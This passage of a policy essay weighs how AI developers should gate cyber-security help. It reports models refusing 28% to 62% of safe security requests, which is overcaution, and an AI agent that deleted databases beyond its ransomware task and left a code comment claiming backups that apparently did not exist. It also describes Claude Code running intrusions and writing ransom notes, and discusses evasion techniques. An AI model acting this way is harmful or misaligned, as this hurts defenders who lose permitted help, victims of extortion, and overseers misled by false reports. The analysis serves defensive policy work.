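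If only red teams could get help above level 2, independent researchers would lose help with some of the most serious flaws they find. When a simple flaw lets a stranger run commands on a server, a bounty hunter needs at least a level 4 proof of concept to demonstrate it. Of the 430 proofs of concept that Saebo and colleagues considered, 193 were at level 4.

Anthropic could accommodate these researchers by clarifying what validating a flaw means under Defense Access. It could let verified individuals demonstrate level 3 and 4 flaws on their own copy of the software, and require proof of authorisation before the model accesses anyone else's system. A dishonest user could still run the result elsewhere, so this would work best for flaws that are already widely known, or for flaws the maker has not yet announced and the researcher reports directly to the maker. When experts would disagree about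 whether to allow a request, asking for verification would burden an honest user less than refusing.

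## Do defenders need help with keeping access, spreading and evading detection?

After breaking in, the gang at the joinery still had to keep its access (persistence), obtain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation), move to other machines (lateral movement) and avoid notice (evasion). Red teams do all of this too, but only evasion works against the defenders' monitoring. For Fable 5, Anthropic classes the first three as high-risk dual use and evasion as prohibited use.

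### Keeping access and spreading

Red teams use persistence, escalation and lateral movement to find weaknesses that inspecting machines one at a time would miss. In early 2023, CISA's red team attacked a US federal agency without warning its staff. The team got in through a known flaw in an unpatched web server, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. It then found too few barriers between parts of the network and too much trust between systems. The danger was in how much an intruder could reach from each machine, and moving through the network was the most convincing way to show it.

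Incident responders mostly need to recognise these skills. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intrusion in which criminals kept access to a company's network for nearly two months. They copied data out over about ten hours, then went quiet until the 26th day, when they took passwords from the backup server. Two days later they scanned the network. They controlled machines through several programs, including Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, which companies sell to red teams. Removing only one of these programs could have left the criminals another way in.

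The long stay also gave the defenders repeated chances to find the intruder, because intruders leave more traces each time they return. A model that explains how intruders keep access, and where the evidence usually is, helps responders find them. That explanation adds little for criminals who can already keep access.

Office technicians use milder versions of the same skills. A technician at the joinery might set the backup program to start with the computer, use an administrator's rights to install a printer, and log in to another machine to repair it. A rule against all these skills would therefore obstruct people who aren't involved in security testing.

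Linder and colleagues show how much the target matters with the two requests about starting a program automatically. One concerns Windows, and the other concerns a brand of network device. Both ask for detailed guidance and a way to automate the job. ATT&CK and the kill chain classify them identically, but the experts did not rate them identically:

| | Windows computer | Network device |
|---|---|---|
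| ATT&CK technique | Automatic start by script | Automatic start by script |
| Kill chain phase | Installation | Installation |
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Many legitimate Windows programs start automatically, and antivirus software would probably detect a malicious one. Detection is weaker on network devices, and fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a program start automatically on them.

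The "negligible" ratings for defensive benefit are odd, because Linder and colleagues also describe the Windows request as having "meaningful defensive relevance". Perhaps the experts reasoned that starting a program automatically doesn't protect anything by itself. The strictest sample policy requires at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse both requests, including the technician's. A policy can allow one and refuse the other only if it uses risk, complexity or frequency as a criterion and doesn't also require a defensive benefit.

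Weak detection on network devices also makes explanations more valuable to defenders, because a responder who suspects tampering has fewer tools for checking such a device than for checking an office computer. A model could therefore tell anyone how to look for unauthorised changes on the device, but require verification before writing code that makes lasting changes to it. On Windows, it could write ordinary start-up scripts for everyone.

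How much a model adds also depends on which tools people already have. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider (2020), in *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools*, found well-established tools for the first phases of an attack but little variety for the phases after the break-in. At that time, help with spreading through a network might have added more than help with scanning it. The gap has probably narrowed. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) ranks offensive tools by the number of control servers its researchers found on the internet. Most of the top twenty are at least partly open source, and many are mainly for controlling and extending access after a break-in. So v in the earlier calculation is probably lower for common office systems than it was in 2020, though it may still be high for unusual equipment that the public tools don't cover.

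An intruder can escalate privileges either by exploiting a flaw in the computer's own software or by finding a careless setting, such as a password in a file that every employee can read. For software flaws, the same distinctions apply as for other exploits, from a harmless crash to a finished attack. Administrators want to find careless settings before anyone else does, so a model should help them check their own machines.

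The case for a tighter rule begins when the model carries out these techniques itself. Among the accounts Anthropic banned, lateral movement predicted a high risk score better than any other technique, and a model that moves through a network by itself can also go beyond what the owner agreed to. Developers should therefore ask for the owner's permission before a model spreads from one live machine to another. Someone who wants to understand the same step on a practice network they built at home needs much less checking.

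### What evasion does to the other defences

Evasion makes every other step more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gang takes five steps after breaking in, and the firm watching the joinery has an independent 30% chance of noticing each one. The gang then has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of finishing unnoticed. Help that makes one step unnecessary raises this to 0.7⁴, or 24%. Help with evasion that halves the chance of noticing each step raises it to 0.85⁵, or 44%. If the gang could switch off all record-keeping unnoticed after its first step, its chance would be 70%.

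Log tampering also does harm after the intrusion ends. If the gang erases the records, responders may be unable to tell the joinery whether anyone copied the customers' details, and the owner may have to warn every customer as a precaution. Responders may also miss a hidden way back in. A covert control channel prolongs the attack, because defenders can't cut off a connection they haven't found.

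The other argument for restriction is that detection engineers seem to work mostly on known behaviour, since they usually reproduce a documented technique and then write a rule for it. Elastic Security Labs' *Detection Engineering* has two examples from 2026. Researchers at Elastic, a company that sells detection software, rebuilt one component of a known criminal campaign and confirmed that their product flagged it. They also studied how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Elastic reported that its existing rules covered every stage. Elastic was assessing its own product, and a comparison after the event is weaker evidence than an alert during the attack. Still, the comparison suggests that an unusual attacker can behave in familiar ways.

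Attackers who try to hide often reuse known methods. Cobalt Strike lets its users change how their control traffic looks. About half of the servers with such settings that Recorded Future found in 2025 used the same publicly known set, which both criminals and state-backed groups relied on. The figure includes only servers that Recorded Future's methods recognise, so it probably misses the most original attackers.

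Many criminals hardly try to hide. Security Today's *AI is Supercharging Old-School Cybercriminal Tactics* (2025) quotes the head of Elastic's research team, who says attackers are "shifting from stealth to speed" with waves of opportunistic attacks. The agents that broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds had little need to stay hidden for weeks. A restriction on evasion would therefore matter most against patient intruders, such as spies and the gangs that spend time inside a large victim's network before demanding money.

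### Why red teams say they cannot do without it

Many companies now run endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour and can stop a program or alert the security staff. If it stops a red team's first program, the client learns only that the product caught that program, not whether an intruder with a better one could reach the backups or whether anyone would respond. A client giving testers a leg-up should not switch off security controls, so the testers have to get past the protection to test anything behind it.

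CISA's tests found weaknesses in how organisations detect and respond to intruders. CISA (2024) describes the exercise at the federal agency as a long-term simulation of a state-backed attack, which also measured how long such an intruder could stay. Nobody noticed the red team for five months. Afterwards, the testers worked with the agency's defenders to improve their detection. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another assessment, in which a critical infrastructure organisation relied too heavily on endpoint protection. The organisation detected some of what the red team did but was slow to respond. A red team that the endpoint software had stopped at once might have left the organisation too confident in that software.

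In the federal exercise, one of the agency's faults was a "known-bad" approach to detection, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency*. This approach looks for signs already linked to earlier attacks, such as particular files or internet addresses, which attackers can easily change. Rules that look for behaviour are harder to evade, because a new program may still have to take the same actions as earlier ones. The finding therefore seems to weaken the case for relying on lists of old signs more than the claim that studying known techniques is enough.

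The exercise also doesn't show that red teams need new evasion techniques. The agency collected its logs poorly and didn't review its endpoint alerts every day, so an intruder using well-known methods might also have gone undetected there for months. Organisations that already read their alerts and have dealt with the obvious gaps would learn more from inventive evasion.

Makers of security products have a clearer need for this help. In January 2025, Elastic extended its bug bounty to the rules its products use to detect attacks. For the first eight months or so, it invited researchers to run a program of their choice on a protected Windows computer without triggering an alert. A submission that set off only low-severity alerts could earn a low reward, and one that set off none could earn a medium reward. Elastic excluded well-documented techniques unless the researcher had added something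 new. Elastic already ran automated attack simulations and its own penetration tests, so it was paying for evasions that its staff had not thought of.

This supports the red teams' argument that makers need someone to show them the gaps. But Elastic's customers benefit only after a researcher reports the gap and Elastic closes it. A red team that tests one organisation and saves a successful evasion for its next client leaves the others exposed. It also has a commercial reason not to report the evasion, since a fix would make the method useless.

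### The dispute over publishing offensive tools

Security specialists argued about this trade-off long before language models could write code. Researchers often publish programs that imitate attacks. Critics object that this gives criminals free tools they would otherwise have to pay to develop. Supporters reply that the tools help newcomers learn, keep penetration testers up to date and let defenders prepare for newly discovered techniques. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) calls the subject "a point of great controversy".

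Neither side had much evidence, and Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, set out to supply some. Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, took public code that attackers could build into their own programs and identified the patterns it would leave in those programs. Searching a large collection of malware for these patterns showed which groups had used which code. The study covered 80 projects and 29 scripts, including tools that other companies had already reported, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020). Another account, *Malware gangs love open source* (2020), gives a total of 129 tools.

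Attackers at every skill level used public tools. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. A more capable group, mostly criminals, adapted the code to their needs. The most capable, often backed by states, combined public code with private tools. One such group, Turla, used the public testing framework Metasploit for the initial break-in. If the attack failed, the victim found only traces of a program that anyone could have used.

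The Daily Swig reported that Litvak particularly doubted the benefits of frameworks that control compromised machines, because they contain nearly everything an intruder needs. Litvak conceded that hard data on the benefits of publication were missing. The map also shows only which tools attackers used, not what they would have done without them. A well-funded group might have built its own. Litvak thought that limited resources were a major reason for criminals to use public code, so small gangs probably saved more by using it.

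Publication also helped defenders, because once Litvak knew what a public library looked like inside a program, a detection rule could search for it. This way, Intezer found Lazarus group tools that almost no security product had detected. Litvak therefore favoured a compromise in which researchers publish tools that are hard for attackers to adopt or easy for defenders to recognise. Trend Micro's later *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* calls the misuse of these tools a growing threat.

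A language model can remove this compensation because it can write different code for each user, which only the user and the developer see. Everyone who downloads a public tool gets the same code, so one detection rule can catch many users. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MalGEN, a research system that generates evasive malware for defenders to study. Its samples used an average of 11.3 ATT&CK techniques each. Of the 113 AI systems for security work in the survey, 60 had offensive or dual-use capabilities, so defensive research often produces something an attacker could use. The developer of a hosted model has one advantage over the publisher of a tool, because it can see what it has supplied to each user and could share detection rules based on that.

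### Cobalt Strike and the effort to take it back

Cobalt Strike is the best-known red-team product that criminals use. It dates from 2012, and its current owner, Fortra, sells it to testers who want to imitate an intruder. Criminals obtained older versions, removed the licence checks and shared the cracked copies. Microsoft reports that one such copy helped attackers take over more than 80% of the computer systems of Ireland's health service in 2021. Over two years, attackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. Groups linked to Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran have also used them, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

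By 2024, offensive security tools accounted for about 54% of the malware alerts that Elastic observed, and Cobalt Strike for 27%. Authorised tests presumably caused some of these. A tester's copy of a tool can look much like a criminal's, which makes it harder for defenders to decide whether an alert is real.

In March 2023, a US court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group to act against the servers that criminals used. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) described this as a change of approach. The company's crime unit had previously disrupted the control servers of particular malware families, and now it was helping another company remove illegal copies of a legitimate product.

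Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that after two years, the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains and were taking down newly found servers in less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks elsewhere. A related police operation, led by the UK's National Crime Agency, reported 690 addresses to service providers in 27 countries, which took down 593 of them.

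These impressive figures come from Fortra itself, and they count copies and servers. Attacks may not have fallen as much. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that most of the domains were under US jurisdiction. Attackers could therefore move elsewhere. The same executive told ITPro that attackers had changed their methods, as Fortra had expected. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police action against attackers' servers often had only a temporary effect.

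Data from the following year fit this pattern. Recorded Future attributed about two-thirds of the control servers for offensive tools to Cobalt Strike in 2024 and a little over half in 2025, although the number of Cobalt Strike detections fell only slightly. Suppose there were 100 servers in 2024, 67 of them running Cobalt Strike. If 64 ran it in 2025 and made up 52% of the total, there were about 123 servers altogether, and the number running other tools had risen from 33 to 59. Part of this increase came from Recorded Future tracking more tools, but tools already in its rankings grew as well. RedGuard, for example, went from about 2% of the total to 5%.

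Recorded Future's counts don't contradict Fortra's 80% figure, since they cover a different period and include authorised users. Together, they suggest that a tool's owner can make unlicensed copies much scarcer, but that determined attackers then switch to something else. The campaign took two years, a court order and police from several countries. Preventing the leaks would have been easier, which is an argument for checking users carefully before a model gives them comparable help.

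### The theft from FireEye

In December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that state-backed hackers had stolen its red team's tools. FireEye (2020) said that the tools ranged from simple scripts to complete frameworks similar to Cobalt Strike. Many were already public, some were public tools that the red team had modified to evade basic detection, and others were the company's own work.

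FireEye didn't know whether the thieves meant to use its tools or publish them, so it published ways to detect them. Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* quotes the company as saying it had developed more than 300 countermeasures. It shared these with partners and government agencies, and listed the flaws organisations should fix to make the tools less useful. At the time of the announcement, FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools.

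FireEye could respond so quickly because it knew exactly what it had lost. A detection rule for a known tool is comparatively easy to write, and any organisation can install it. If a thousand users had each got a different evasion technique from a model, nobody would have had a list of those techniques to write rules from, unless the model's developer had kept one.

FireEye said the tools stolen from its red team contained no exploits for unknown flaws and relied on well-documented methods that other red teams also used. The company had a reason to play down the theft, and endpoint protection has improved since 2020. But if its description is accurate, a leading red team, which had tested clients around the world for more than 15 years, did most of its work by adapting known techniques. It needed some evasion, since it modified public tools to get past basic detection, but apparently little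 that was wholly new.

### Explaining, reproducing and inventing an evasion

The evidence suggests that the rules should depend on the kind of help. Models should explain to everyone how known evasions work and what evidence they leave. A detection engineer can't write a detection rule for something they don't understand, and the joinery's owner may reasonably ask why the antivirus software missed the gang. ATT&CK already describes hundreds of techniques publicly, so refusing would protect very little. An explanation becomes more dangerous when it covers how to defeat the current version of a particular product, because it then gives the user instructions as well as understanding.

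Reproducing a known evasion in a laboratory mainly helps detection engineers and the makers of security products. They often don't need a working version. If an engineer only needs to test whether a rule recognises certain log entries, a model can write samples, which would be useless to an attacker. This won't work when the engineer doesn't yet know what traces the technique leaves. A model should then help verified defenders reproduce it on an isolated machine, with a harmless program in place of malware. Anthropic's Defense Access already covers detection engineering and accepts individuals, so it would be a natural place for this permission. Giving everyone this permission would be riskier, because a known evasion still works against organisations that haven't updated their protection, which may well include the joinery.

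Inventing new evasions deserves the tightest rule of the three. Nobody has a detection rule for a new evasion, so attackers gain the most from it, and defenders gain little until the maker of the evaded product learns about it. A developer could limit this help to security companies testing their own products and approved red teams with an authorised target. It could also require red teams to report any successful evasion to the product's maker within a set time after the test. Testers might resent giving up a method they could have sold again. But their strongest public argument for evasion is that makers fix gaps when someone shows them, and this condition would require testers to do so.

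The difficult cases fall between reproducing a known technique and inventing a new one. FireEye's red team changed public tools just enough to get past basic detection, and many testers would want a model to do the same. One possible test is to treat the result as known if an up-to-date version of the security product detects it, and as new otherwise, however small the change. Elastic's bounty drew a similar line by excluding documented techniques unless the researcher had modified them. A developer can't run every security product against every answer, so the test would work better for setting the terms of access than for judging single requests.

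Such a rule would exclude independent researchers who want to earn Elastic's reward, since they can't get Red Team Access by themselves. The maker of the product could vouch for them, because it knows who has joined its programme and will receive the results.

Defenders need less help from models with log tampering than with other kinds of evasion. The experts who worked with Linder and colleagues considered clearing logs unusual in routine defence, although something similar might occur in a rare audit or investigation. Penetration testers normally need explicit permission in their contract to do it. A red team can also make its point by showing that it had obtained the rights to delete logs, without deleting any. Models should therefore explain the signs of tampering to anyone and help verified defenders test in a laboratory whether their logs would survive it. They should refuse to erase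 logs on live systems even when a contract allows it, because an exception would serve very few people.

Testers already have plenty of tools for covert command and control, so a model's refusal to write another ordinary control program makes little difference to a red team with a Cobalt Strike licence or a gang with a cracked copy. The restriction matters for channels that monitoring tools can't yet recognise. A developer could treat those like any other new evasion technique, and reserve them for red teams that have permission to attack a named network and will tell the makers of the monitoring tools what got through.

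## Do defenders need help with taking data, extortion and destruction?

The gang at the joinery finished by copying the customer records, encrypting the files and backups, and demanding money. Testers' rules mostly exclude these steps, but defenders still have to prepare for them. They need to know whether anyone would notice the records being copied, and whether the business could reopen without paying the ransom. A model can usually help them find out without making anything a criminal could use.

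### What the attack needs and the honest work does not

The table pairs each of the attacker's final skills with the closest legitimate activity.

| Attacker's skill | Closest legitimate activity | What the attack needs | What the legitimate work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk exfiltration | Testing whether leak detection works | Real records, and a destination the owner doesn't control | Dummy records, and a note of what went where and when |
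| Ransomware | Testing security software and recovery | Files the victim can't replace, and a key the victim can't get | Disposable files and a timed restoration |
| Wipers (programs that destroy data) | Recovery drills; erasing old disks | Data the owner wants to keep | A working backup, or proof that nobody needs the data |
| Denial of service | Load testing | Traffic that is hard to block or trace | Measured traffic, the host's agreement and a way to stop |
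| Worms (malware that spreads by itself) | Measuring how far an intruder could get | A program that picks its own next target | A map of the connections between named machines |
| Sabotage of physical processes | Testing control and safety systems | Equipment in use | A test rig, with engineers present |

The firm that monitors the joinery's records could test its leak detection by planting a file of a few thousand invented customer records and copying it out of the network, which should trigger an alert. Since the customers aren't real, it does no harm if a stranger intercepts the file. A model can write such records for anyone who asks.

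A company can test its security software against ransomware separately from its ability to recover. To test the software, it can run a ransomware simulator, which creates many files of its own, rapidly rewrites them as real ransomware would, and reports whether anything intervened. Testing recovery requires no encryption. The joinery's owner could treat the file server as lost for a day, restore the backup to a spare computer, check that the payroll opens, and time the exercise. Anthropic classes disaster planning as benign, so Fable 5 should help design the drill.

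The drill should also check the backups for tampering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who altered a victim's backups, so that restoring them would have reinfected the systems.

Ransomware simulators can make a security product look better or worse than it is, because the product may recognise the simulator itself or ignore a program that only touches its own files. Makers of security products can check their work against real ransomware in isolated laboratories, and they already have large collections of it, so they have little need for a model to write more.

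Load testing is easier to separate from an attack. A shop that expects a holiday rush sends simulated customers to its website in growing numbers until the site slows down. It uses known machines and warns the company that hosts the site. An attacker wants traffic from so many places that the victim can't block it. Some organisations need to know whether they could withstand such an attack, and they can hire specialist firms to generate realistic attack traffic. A model can help plan either kind of test and interpret the results, but it doesn't have to assemble the traffic sources.

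A worm is hard to keep within the limits of any agreement between a tester and a client, because it selects targets automatically and may reach a supplier's network before anyone can stop it. A red team can instead show how far a worm could spread by recording which machines the team could have reached from each one it controlled.

### Where a substitute may not be realistic enough

Dummy data doesn't solve every problem with exfiltration tests. To test whether its controls would stop a large transfer, a company has to send a large file through them to somewhere outside the network. Anthropic's ban covers only stolen data, so it shouldn't apply to a test that sends invented records to a server the company rents. But a model can't use the server's internet address to identify who rents it.

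In one of Linder and colleagues' examples, a user asks a model to search a company's storage for personal and financial records and make secure off-site backups of the sensitive ones. The experts thought legitimate users would make such requests quite commonly, but rated the risk as high, since an off-site backup and a theft can involve the same steps. The developer could therefore ask verified testers to register the destination in advance and show that the client controls it. With that check in place, testers can send a full-size set of dummy data through the client's real security controls. If they also have to avoid detection, they need help with evasion and should meet the tighter conditions for that.

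Malware analysts have a stronger case for help with the harmful program itself. Anthropic lets them take samples apart in principle, but it prohibits modifying or debugging malware, and analysts sometimes do both. For instance, a sample may not run in a laboratory, or it may be missing a component that the analyst has to rebuild to understand the rest.

Defenders can often learn what they need by reading a sample of existing ransomware, though, without writing any. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), who leads threat research at the security company Sysdig, examined an attack in which an AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's server and left a ransom note. The agent's code created a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. Clark could therefore warn that paying would not bring the records back, which is one of the most useful things a ransomware victim can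 learn.

So a model could, for anyone, analyse malware samples and write tools that reverse the damage. For verified analysts working on isolated machines, it could also repair or rebuild one component of a sample at a time, leaving out the part that spreads or destroys. An analyst who needs the complete program usually has the original.

Practising is hardest for operators of power grids and payment systems, because they can't easily do it on live systems. Many use test rigs, which combine real control devices with a simulation of the machinery those devices would control. Operators can use a rig to test whether an intruder could send a dangerous instruction and whether the safety system would reject it. But copying a whole plant is expensive, and a rig may lack the odd settings that have built up in the live plant over thirty years.

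Some operators will therefore want trials on live systems. They can approximate these by testing during planned maintenance, with the controller disconnected from the machinery. A red team can also prove that it reached the controls and then stop. Both approaches need a model's help with getting in and moving through the network, which Anthropic offers for critical systems under Specialized Access, but not with pushing a turbine past its limits. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for that tier, which is reasonable because most of the operators' security work is ordinary defence.

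A ban on sabotage must also allow maintenance. Linder and colleagues describe a request to update a hospital's backup power system. Most of it is routine, but one instruction would delay emergency power unless the user still had an account at the hospital. The experts gave it the highest risk rating. A rule against all work on hospital power would block the engineers who keep it running, so the model has to check for the instruction that makes the system less safe.

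### What models have contributed to extortion

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). In about a month, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had helped to steal, but didn't encrypt anything.

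Claude took part in nearly every step of the intrusion and in the extortion that followed. It helped decide which data to take and sorted thousands of personal, financial and medical records. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's own figures and regulations the victim might have broken, with demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000. It also drew up alternatives to a direct demand, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals in it.

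The criminal had given Claude a standing cover story about authorised security testing under support contracts. Real testers have such contracts, so the story could plausibly have excused the break-in, but not a ransom note, because no test requires a client to pay for silence. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

The same report describes a seller in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware and apparently could not have written the encryption alone. The seller offered the ransomware on criminal forums while claiming it was for "educational and research use only".

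Thefts carried out with Claude's help grew larger in 2026. Anthropic disrupted several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment. Another member of the group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in roughly 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Separately, a Russian-speaking criminal took 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

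One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of paid bounties is poor evidence that someone can be trusted with a less restricted model.

The politically motivated hacker who tampered with backups wanted to expose people rather than make money. With Claude's help, this one person built a search engine for stolen data, filled it with tens of millions of entries and published it, so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Most of that work was ordinary database programming, which an AI developer could easily miss if it watched only for hacking techniques.

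Anthropic says people still made most decisions about whom to attack and how to profit, and directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. The agent that Clark studied seems to have had more freedom, although Silicon Canals reported that a person had chosen the target and supplied the servers and passwords. After encrypting the records, the agent deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this. The payment address in the ransom note matched a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have made it up.

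If the agent lost the key, the attack could have destroyed a company's data without earning its operator anything. Human extortionists have a reason to keep the key, since victims stop paying if paying never gets their data back. According to ManageEngine, the operator returned within weeks with a program built to destroy AI models and their training data.

Newer cases still mix human and automated work. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*, reported a September attack in which a ransomware group took a school estate's financial data. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, called it the first such hybrid that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. That is hard to reconcile with CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, which covers a survey by Semperis, another security company. The 84% is the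 share of surveyed victims who said their attackers had used AI. Victims can seldom see how an attacker wrote a program or a message, so the figure is better evidence of what they believe than of what models did.

### Why refuse what is technically simple?

Copying and encrypting files is easy. The agent in Clark's case used an encryption function built into the victim's database. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that help with simple tasks may add little to what a user could find through a web search. If so, refusing that help does little to protect victims.

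Criminal prices support part of this objection. The UK seller charged $400 for the ransomware and $1,200 for a tool that disguises programs from security software, so hiding the program apparently cost more than the program itself. A would-be extortionist with $400 could also get ransomware without a model's help.

Attackers don't seem to ask for much help with the final steps either. Exfiltration and damage each made up 2.8% of the 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded, though automated exfiltration became somewhat more common in the second half of their study. The shares may be low because attackers manage these steps alone, or because Anthropic caught many of them before they got that far.

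But a task that is simple for a professional may be too hard for someone else, as the UK seller shows. Simple work can also be slow. Finding the damaging files in a stolen terabyte requires no technical skill, but it takes weeks of labour, which a model can do in hours. Anthropic argues that this makes some victims worth attacking for the first time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one small firm in ten would pay $20,000, so that each attack earns $2,000 on average. If the work costs the gang $3,000 per victim, it will lose money on small firms and leave them alone. If a model reduces the cost to $300, the gang will attack as many as it can find.

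Because these skills have little defensive value, the developer also doesn't need a precise estimate of uplift to justify refusing. Take the earlier example of 20 malicious requests that each lead to $200,000 of harm, and suppose that only 2% of this harm depends on the model (v = 0.02). Refusing then prevents $80,000 of harm. Suppose also that defenders make 100 legitimate requests for working ransomware, worth $50 each, and that simulators and existing samples already provide 90% of the benefit. Refusing then costs defenders $500, and would be worthwhile even if v were as low as 0.0002.

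The larger cost of a ban comes from wrongly blocking requests that only resemble the banned ones. People constantly ask models to encrypt laptops, delete old files, copy databases and schedule backups. Suppose there are a million such requests, worth $10 each, and users could get half of that value elsewhere, so each blocked request costs them $5. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of these requests costs users $50,000, and the ban still does more good than harm. At 2% it costs them $100,000, which is more than the harm the ban prevents. A ban on these skills is easy to justify as long as it is narrow.

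Severity matters most where the worst case is catastrophic. A model that raises the chance of a fatal power failure at a hospital by a tenth of a percentage point may do more expected harm than one that doubles the number of defaced websites. But severity can't entirely replace uplift as a criterion. Guru and colleagues add their scores for an attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact, so an account can score highly even if one of the three is close to zero. That suits their purpose of deciding which accounts deserve attention. Multiplying uplift by severity, as in the calculation above, makes more sense for refusals, because a refusal can't prevent harm that would have happened anyway.

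### Acts that nobody can authorise

Defenders rarely need some of these skills, such as writing a complete ransomware program, which makes them hard to justify. A security laboratory might occasionally have a good reason to ask for such a program, and an AI developer could in principle check the laboratory and make an exception. The case for refusing depends on how few such laboratories there are and how well substitutes for a complete program work, and both could change.

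Other acts are harmful no matter who requests them, because owners can consent only to losing what is theirs. The joinery's owner may have an old server wiped before selling it. But a bank can't agree on its customers' behalf to delay their wages, and a power company can't accept the risk of a blackout on behalf of a hospital. A worm that spreads beyond the agreed network affects people who never agreed to it. Nobody can authorise extortion, because it means threatening someone who hasn't agreed. Stronger identity checks don't make these acts any less harmful, which is a good reason to ban them in every access tier.

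Such a ban should cover the act, not everything written about it. A company rehearsing its response to ransomware may want a realistic ransom note to show its directors. A model can write one about an invented gang and theft, but it should not write one from real stolen files.

Sorting stolen data is harder to judge. After a breach, a company has to find out whose details the thieves took so that it can warn those people, and its staff may search a copy of the same files the extortionist is searching. Both might ask a model to pick out every medical record and bank account number. A model can't always tell which of them is asking, and a rule that refused both would delay the warnings. The company then needs a list of people to contact, while the extortionist needs to know how much the victim can afford and which disclosure would hurt most, so a model can make the contact list and refuse to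 set the ransom.

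## How much do the restrictions hinder defenders?

Developers' safeguards often block security work that the developers consider acceptable. Two studies have counted such refusals, and several security teams have described what they did when a model stopped helping them. Nobody has measured how much damage the refusals do.

### Safe requests that current models refuse

The most recent figures come from CyberDualEval, the set of 430 tasks that Saebo and colleagues used to rate proofs of concept. For each task, they separately asked ten models to find and explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept, and to write an exploit.

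Saebo and colleagues count all 430 analysis requests as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept that would leave an attacker with most of the work still to do. They count the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits as risky. Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service, refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models refused only 15 requests in total.

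Saebo and colleagues compare models by "refusal quality", which is the share of safe requests a model answers plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0. A crude rule that allows analysis and refuses the rest would score 0.733, and none of the ten models scored higher.

| Model or rule | Analysis requests answered | All safe requests answered | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
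|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow analysis, refuse the rest | 100% | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Astra and Opus 5.5 lose points for different reasons. Astra refused every request for a proof of concept or exploit but only five requests for analysis, which is almost exactly what OpenAI said the default model would do. If we counted every proof of concept as risky, Astra would score 0.988. Defenders who dislike its refusals disagree with OpenAI's policy, so a more accurate filter wouldn't satisfy them.

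Opus 5.5 refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. The tasks came from public sources, and Anthropic considers it low-risk to find flaws that other tools already find, so many of these refusals probably fall within Anthropic's "safety margin".

The two more permissive closed models were poor at telling the two kinds of proof of concept apart. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer ones and 13% of the riskier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer ones (93%) than the riskier ones (76%).

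Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters and automatic switches to another model. The models themselves declined the other 28. This makes verified access easier to offer, because a developer can loosen a filter for one customer without retraining the model.

When a filter interrupts Opus 5.5, Anthropic's service passes the request to the older Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues stopped the test at that point and recorded a refusal, which accounts for all but five of Opus 5.5's refusals. The 62% therefore shows how often people with safe requests would have lost the model they had chosen, but some of them might still have got a good answer from Opus 5.

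Refusals can also come late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before it was cut off, so a defender could wait through a long job and get nothing usable. Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate.

### What the benchmark leaves out

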